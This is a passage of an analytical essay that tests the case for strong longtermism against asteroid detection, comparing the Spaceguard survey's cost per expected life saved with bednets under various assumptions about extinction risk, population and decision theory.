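Since he wrote, NASA has shown that it can move an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of a larger asteroid, at 14,000 miles per hour, and changed its orbit. The test showed that a spacecraft can find and hit such a small target. But Dimorphos is only about 160 metres across, and an asteroid 10 km across has roughly 240,000 times its volume. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by nearly 3 millimetres per second. The same collision with a 10 km asteroid would shift its position by something like a hundred metres after a century, far less than the Earth's width of nearly 13,000 km.

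Nuclear explosions are more promising. A 2006 NASA study, quoted by Open Philanthropy, estimated that setting them off near an asteroid would be 10 to 100 times as effective as the non-nuclear methods it examined. But even a hundredfold improvement on DART would move a 10 km asteroid only about 10 km in a century, so a serious attempt would need much larger devices or many launches. The same study found that existing or planned rockets couldn't directly reach the orbits of 30% to 80% of potentially hazardous objects. No deflection system is ready even for small asteroids, according to a talk by NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, reported in The Washington Times (2026).

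Still, the 5% doesn't depend on deflection alone. The workshop expected several decades' warning of an asteroid impact, and people who knew the date could store food, build shelters and work out how to grow crops without much sunlight. With that much time, 5% seems cautious. But the 5% has to apply to the cases in which humanity would otherwise die out. If humanity would usually survive without any warning, those cases would be the worst impacts, for which stockpiles might not be enough.

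### Could someone aim an asteroid at us?

A technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Carl Sagan was among the scientists who raised this worry in the 1990s. Because natural impacts are so rare, even a small chance of misuse could matter. If deflection technology created a 1 in 150 million chance per century that someone would steer a 10 km asteroid into the Earth, this would cancel out the benefit of eliminating the natural risk from undiscovered asteroids.

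The usual reply is that asteroids make poor weapons. An attacker would have to wait years or decades for the impact, while other countries could track the asteroid by telescope, and would probably be harmed by the impact too. Any state capable of the attack could use nuclear missiles instead. This reply is convincing when applied to a government with ordinary military aims. It is less convincing for a group that wants to kill everyone, although such a group would need a space programme.

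Large asteroids would also be harder to use as weapons. If we can't move a 10 km asteroid, we can't aim one at Earth either, and steering an asteroid into Earth takes more precision than deflecting it away. Deliberate redirection is a more realistic threat with asteroids a few hundred metres across, which could devastate a region but not end humanity.

The objection applies much more to deflection than to detection. Spaceguard's telescopes can't move an asteroid, although an attacker could use its catalogue to find one. Someone worried about misuse could support the survey and oppose building deflection systems until an asteroid is on its way to Earth. The drawback is that work on deflection would start later if that ever happened. Newberry cites concerns about spreading dangerous information as one reason for not examining deflection more closely.

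### What more money would buy

By November 2026 astronomers knew of more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) estimates that they have found about 95% of those over 1 km, but only about 40% of those between 140 metres and 1 km. Current programmes focus mostly on the smaller group, because Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of all near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres by 2020.

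NASA's main project is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat instead of by reflected sunlight. *Why we need the NEO Surveyor space telescope* (Dreier, 2023) gives its cost as about $1.2 billion. In May 2025 it was on track for launch in 2027, according to *House SS&T Hearing on Planetary Defense, May 2025* (2025). *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) expected it to help raise the share of 140-metre asteroids in the catalogue from 38% to about 76% over five years.

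The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, will find many more asteroids during its general survey of the sky. In 2013 Yeomans cited simulations in which its 8.4-metre telescope catalogued about 25% of the 140-metre asteroids in five years and 45% in ten. The Watchers predicts that Rubin and Europe's new Flyeye telescope will detect fast-moving asteroids and others that spend much of their time close to the Sun in the sky.

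Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $1.2 billion for finding the remaining 10 km asteroids matches the cost of NEO Surveyor only by coincidence. Newberry extrapolated the figure from past spending, most of which went on the search for smaller objects. It doesn't correspond to any programme for finding the last 10 km asteroids, and it is hard to see what such a programme would do. Asteroids that size are bright, so if any are still undetected, NEO Surveyor and Rubin will probably find them in the course of other work. Governments have already committed the money for both.

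Harris estimated in 2012 that 16 more years of surveys for smaller asteroids, at a cost of about $1 billion, would reduce expected deaths from 64 a year to 33. That is about $2 million per death averted, 500 times the cost of averting one with bednets.

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that donors could support the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation. At the time of Open Philanthropy's report, B612 was raising money for a $450 million space telescope, which was also meant to find asteroids of 140 metres and up. It later abandoned the project. The Planetary Society campaigns for public funding, so a small gift might in principle lead to much more government spending. But Dreier, who runs its space policy work, found that NASA's asteroid budget grew mainly when asteroids suited the agency's plans for human spaceflight. The 2005 law brought in almost no money for five years. Even a successful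 campaign would mostly pay for finding 140-metre asteroids.

More money could still reduce the risk of a 10 km impact if it went to detecting comets. Larger telescopes that cover the whole sky would spot them further out, and the Rubin Observatory may already do some of this. But the search would never be complete, because new comets keep arriving. Newberry expects it to be much less cost-effective than the asteroid search unless detection techniques improve a great deal.

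## Does the result support strong longtermism?

If the asteroid inputs are right, the survey cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 3 billion for $71 million, and further detection would cut it by far less for $1.2 billion. Strong longtermism follows only if those small reductions are worth a great many lives, and if the same is true of something people can still fund.

### Would something else kill us anyway?

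Preventing an asteroid impact saves all later generations only if nothing else causes human extinction first. Thorstad develops this objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023), pointing out that many people who worry about extinction think it may well happen from some other cause. In *The Precipice*, for example, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10 billion people live in each century, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The chance of surviving one more century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. Adding up the lives in each century, weighted by the chance of getting that far, gives:

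expected later lives = 10^10 × (1 − r)/r

If r is 1/6, this comes to 50 billion lives, the number lived in five more centuries. A 1 in 3 billion chance of saving 50 billion people saves about 17 lives in expectation. The survey therefore cost about $4 million per expected life saved, a thousand times as much as saving a life with bednets.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected later lives | Past survey, cost per life | Further detection, cost per life |
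|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 × 10^10 | $4.3 million | $7.2 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10^12 | $215,000 | $360 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^13 | $21,000 | $36 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^14 | $2,100 | $3.6 million |

The survey matches bednets only if r is below about 1 in 5,000, and further detection matches them only if r is below about 1 in 9 million. Our long survival doesn't show that the risk is that low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit on natural risk, 1 in 87,000 per year, is about 1 in 870 per century, and it excludes the risks humans have created.

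This is awkward for longtermists, because the people most worried about extinction have the least reason to value the survey. The danger from asteroids doesn't grow when other dangers do, so the survey reduced risk by a fixed 1 in 3 billion, and a higher r only makes that reduction less valuable. By contrast, *High risk, low reward* shows that in this model, removing a tenth of all the risk in our century is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whatever r is.

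The result also depends on keeping the population at 10 billion per century. In "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", Thorstad recalculates Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios with a 20% existential risk per century. The Earthbound future shrinks from 10^14 lives to 4 × 10^10, and the Solar System future from 10^27 to 4 × 10^19. The Solar System figure is still over 400 times the number at which further detection would match bednets.

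He gets such a high number partly because he generously assumes that people fill the Solar System from the start. If settlement takes 2,700 years and the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has about a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long, and further detection only breaks even. For someone who gives the scenario a 1% chance, detection breaks even if settlement takes about 700 years. So background risk defeats the asteroid example only if enormous populations are unlikely or a long way off. The forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar reply, that humanity could still achieve immense value before dying out, even if it is doomed.

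### Could the danger pass?

The usual reply is that risk is high now but will fall, which Thorstad and others call the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 per century while the danger lasts and 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards, still with 10 billion people per century. The survey then costs about $2,600 per life if the danger lasts two centuries (counting this one), $4,400 if it lasts five, and $68,000 if it lasts twenty. The reply works only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. For it to work for further detection, the later risk would have to be below about 1 in 11 million per century, even if the danger lasted only two centuries.

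Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect this. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped humanity would become wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would reduce the risk by so much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, and the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the people he is answering blame new technology. He also objects that governments may spend less on safety than they should. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

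*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum post, offers a reply that doesn't assume the risk will fall. It argues that a constant rate of risk makes sense only if we are sure of it. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, the chance of surviving another 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000, so assuming it stays constant means being very confident that we will go extinct by then. Some dangers are also one-off. We might have to survive the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, whereas an asteroid could hit in any century. The post puts the chance that something secures our long-term survival at 5% or 10%, and acknowledges that this is a subjective judgement.

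This kind of uncertainty matters a lot because the expected number of later lives depends mostly on the most hopeful possibility. Take someone who is 90% sure that the risk will be 1 in 6 forever and assigns 10% to a permanent risk of one in a million. They should expect about 10^15 later lives, nearly all from the second possibility, which brings the cost of the past survey down to about $210 per life. Further detection would still cost $360,000 per life. Thorstad's argument is therefore much weaker against someone who is unsure about the future than against someone convinced that the risk will stay high. But it shows that the asteroid example depends on a chance of lasting safety, for which the asteroid data provide no evidence.

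### Will there be that many people?

The number of future lives also depends on how many children people have. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at around 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If 30 billion more are born, the survey saves ten lives in expectation, at a cost of $7 million per life.

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked whether leading longtermists had answered objections like these. Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility probably won't last, because groups that have more children will become a larger share of the population, and that some people hope to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad had already responded to the first point in his paper, noting that birth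 rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest and that children often don't follow their parents' example. Still, even a small chance that Greenblatt is right greatly raises the expected number of future lives.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use population models to raise a different problem in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They explain that the usual case for giving priority to preventing extinction assumes that the population would at least partly recover from a smaller catastrophe. In some standard models it never does. Suppose a war kills half the population and destroys half the world's capital. The survivors have as much capital per worker as before, so they earn the same wages and have the same number of children as they would have without the war. Every later generation is then half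 as large as it would have been.

By the same logic, saving someone today can permanently enlarge the population. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 on bednets, which saves a life, and $40,000 on capital, which keeps capital per worker the same. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives, this would add about 275 billion lives per $100, roughly 900,000 times as many as further asteroid detection.

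They don't recommend this as a way to spend money, and they warn that the result requires the model to hold indefinitely. The result is also hard to combine with the main estimate of 10^24, which draws on scenarios in which people fill the available space up to the limit of its resources. If resources set the limit, the population eventually returns to it, so one extra person today makes no lasting difference.

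The objection doesn't refute strong longtermism, since a better way to help the far future would increase the benefit ratio. But it makes the contrast with bednets less clear. Greaves and MacAskill accept that bednets might also be the best option for the far future, though they think this is unlikely.

### Are asteroids a special case?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that longtermism was true of Congress's decision to fund Spaceguard. He relies on his figure of about $7 per life, which his own inputs don't support. He then argues that longtermism is true of few other decisions, because most face at least one of three problems.

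The most basic objection is that large, lasting effects are very improbable. Thorstad imagines an action whose long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance that it saves more than fifty lives is below one in a million, and the chance of an astronomical benefit is too small to matter. Historical research suggests that even enormous shocks can fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

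Even when effects last, the good and bad ones may cancel out. It is still hard to say whether the Roman sack of Carthage made the world better. We may also be unaware of the best options. For example, treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might transform the far future, but nobody knows which children or days.

Asteroid detection largely avoids these problems because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress had a workable plan to consider. Thorstad thinks efforts to reduce the risks from AI and engineered pandemics are more vulnerable to them, because the evidence is thinner and the efforts can backfire. He cites the $30 million or more that effective altruists put into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful, which may instead have helped to fund dangerous systems.

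In Mathers's thread, the commenter trammell replied that Greaves and MacAskill had answered this argument before Thorstad made it. Greaves and MacAskill also recommend giving to the Planetary Society and the B612 Foundation, which accept donations today, so anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to one of them. If that dollar does more good in the long term than a dollar spent on bednets does in the short term, longtermism is true of every such decision, even if asteroids are an unusual case.

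Karthik Tadepalli thought this was evasive. Longtermists mostly give to other causes, such as AI safety, so he saw little point in defending longtermism with a cause few of them prioritize. Trammell answered that asteroids are a deliberately cautious example, and that the reply was only meant to show that Thorstad's paper doesn't refute Greaves and MacAskill's.

Trammell is right about the logic, since the argument needs only one good enough option. But Trammell's claim that donations to asteroid work do more than twice as much good as bednets "even on relatively low estimates of the value of the future" is true of further detection only on the low estimate. On the restricted estimate, only the past survey beats bednets, and new donations can't fund that. It is also doubtful that a gift to either organisation would pay for finding 10 km asteroids.

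Another commenter, David T, suggested that asteroid monitoring may already have all the money it needs. He also argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, it will either end humanity or make today's telescopes irrelevant, so the survey would protect us for only about three decades. On the restricted estimate, counting thirty years of protection instead of a hundred raises the survey's cost from $2,100 to about $7,100 per life saved, which makes it less cost-effective than bednets. Trammell called these reasonable grounds for doubting that the donations do enough good, but noted that they don't appear in Thorstad's paper.

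Greaves and MacAskill argue that if no current project is good enough, a society could pay for research into better ones or invest the money until one appears. This may well be a good answer, but it no longer relies on the asteroid example.

### Are the probabilities too small?

A one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion people has a thousand times the expected value of saving a thousand people for certain. Many people find it fanatical to prefer the gamble on that basis, because it will almost certainly achieve nothing while a thousand people die. Greaves and MacAskill call this objection one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

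The first of their two defences is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles, starting with a guaranteed benefit, in which each step slightly lowers the chance of winning and greatly raises the prize. Anyone who prefers the guaranteed benefit to the last gamble must, if their preferences are consistent, refuse at least one of the steps, however large the prize becomes.

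The other defence is that a society's chances of making a difference aren't tiny. People wear helmets and seat belts to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

This second defence doesn't apply to asteroids. The past survey had a 1 in 3 billion chance of preventing extinction, and further detection has about a 1 in 300 billion chance. A $10,000 share of the funding for further detection would have about a 1 in 36 quadrillion chance. The example with the best data therefore involves much smaller probabilities than the speculative AI example.

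One could reply that the survey is part of a wider effort against many dangers, and that the whole effort's chance of success is what matters. The answer then depends on how we group actions. Someone who ignored any chance below one in a million would give the survey no credit for preventing extinction. They could still credit it with saving lives, since on Newberry's figures it had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an impact by a 1–10 km asteroid that would kill 1.9 billion people.

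### Are we clueless about the far future?

One objection is that we can't know what life will be like in a million years, or what would be good for whoever is alive then. Greaves and MacAskill reply that expected value already allows for this ignorance. Unpredictable side effects plausibly cancel out when we compare two actions, but intended effects don't, because a project designed to reduce a danger is more likely to reduce it than to increase it. This reply works well for asteroid detection, although a catalogue of asteroids could help someone misuse deflection technology.

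The problem is harder when it involves considerations we haven't thought of. A medieval longtermist might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never considered the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can set aside some probability for "everything else" and still act reasonably on what we know.

Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about cases where the evidence doesn't support a single probability. Some philosophers think we should then use a range, and call one option better only if it is better across the whole range. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range would include numbers low enough to favour bednets, but they defend this claim for AI safety. On the main estimate for asteroids, detection still beats bednets even if a 10 km impact has only a 0.01% chance of killing everyone. But if the range includes a permanent one in six risk of extinction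 and a population that stays near 10 billion, bednets are better for some values in the range, so neither option is clearly better.

### Does it matter if future people never exist?

On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Never coming into existence harms no one, so these views remove most of the benefit of preventing extinction. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that the deaths of everyone alive would still be a vast harm. For asteroids, however, a 1 in 3 billion chance of saving 7.6 billion people saves only about two and a half lives in expectation, at $28 million each. The survey would still have the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

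Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about population. They respond by turning to AI, where they think we could improve the lives of a large future population that will exist either way. They also say that the argument fails if we give even modestly less weight to welfare merely because it is in the future. A discount of 0.1% a year has about the same effect on the calculation as a 10% extinction risk per century.

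### Do we need longtermism to justify the survey?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), argue that governments should spend much more on preventing disasters even if future generations don't matter. Using Ord's estimates, they put an average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a policy with what people would pay to reduce their own risk, already justifies a lot of spending. The longtermist argument, by contrast, could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject.

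Their chapter focuses on those three dangers, but asteroid detection passes the same test. On Newberry's near-term inputs, the survey cost between $3,700 and $31,600 per life saved, far below the $9 million at which governments commonly value a life. If the United States counted only its own citizens, about 4% of the world's population, the lower figure would rise to about $90,000. Even if large asteroids kill far fewer people on average than Newberry assumes, as later estimates suggest, the survey was still very good value for a government.

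This test is much easier to pass than a comparison with bednets. A government can reasonably fund a project that costs $1 million per life saved, while a donor looking for the best use of money would reject it. Shulman and Thornley leave longtermism the supplementary role of persuading people to pay for things that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges to help civilisation recover. Searching for the remaining undetected 10 km asteroids would fit that description better than the original survey does.

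So the fact that Spaceguard was worth funding is not evidence for axiological strong longtermism (ASL). Even the past survey's two-to-one advantage over bednets on the restricted estimate isn't enough to establish it. Suppose the most good any option can do is 1 unit in the near future and 2 in the far future. An option within 10% of the best could be worth 1.8 units, with 1 from the near future and only 0.8 from the far future.
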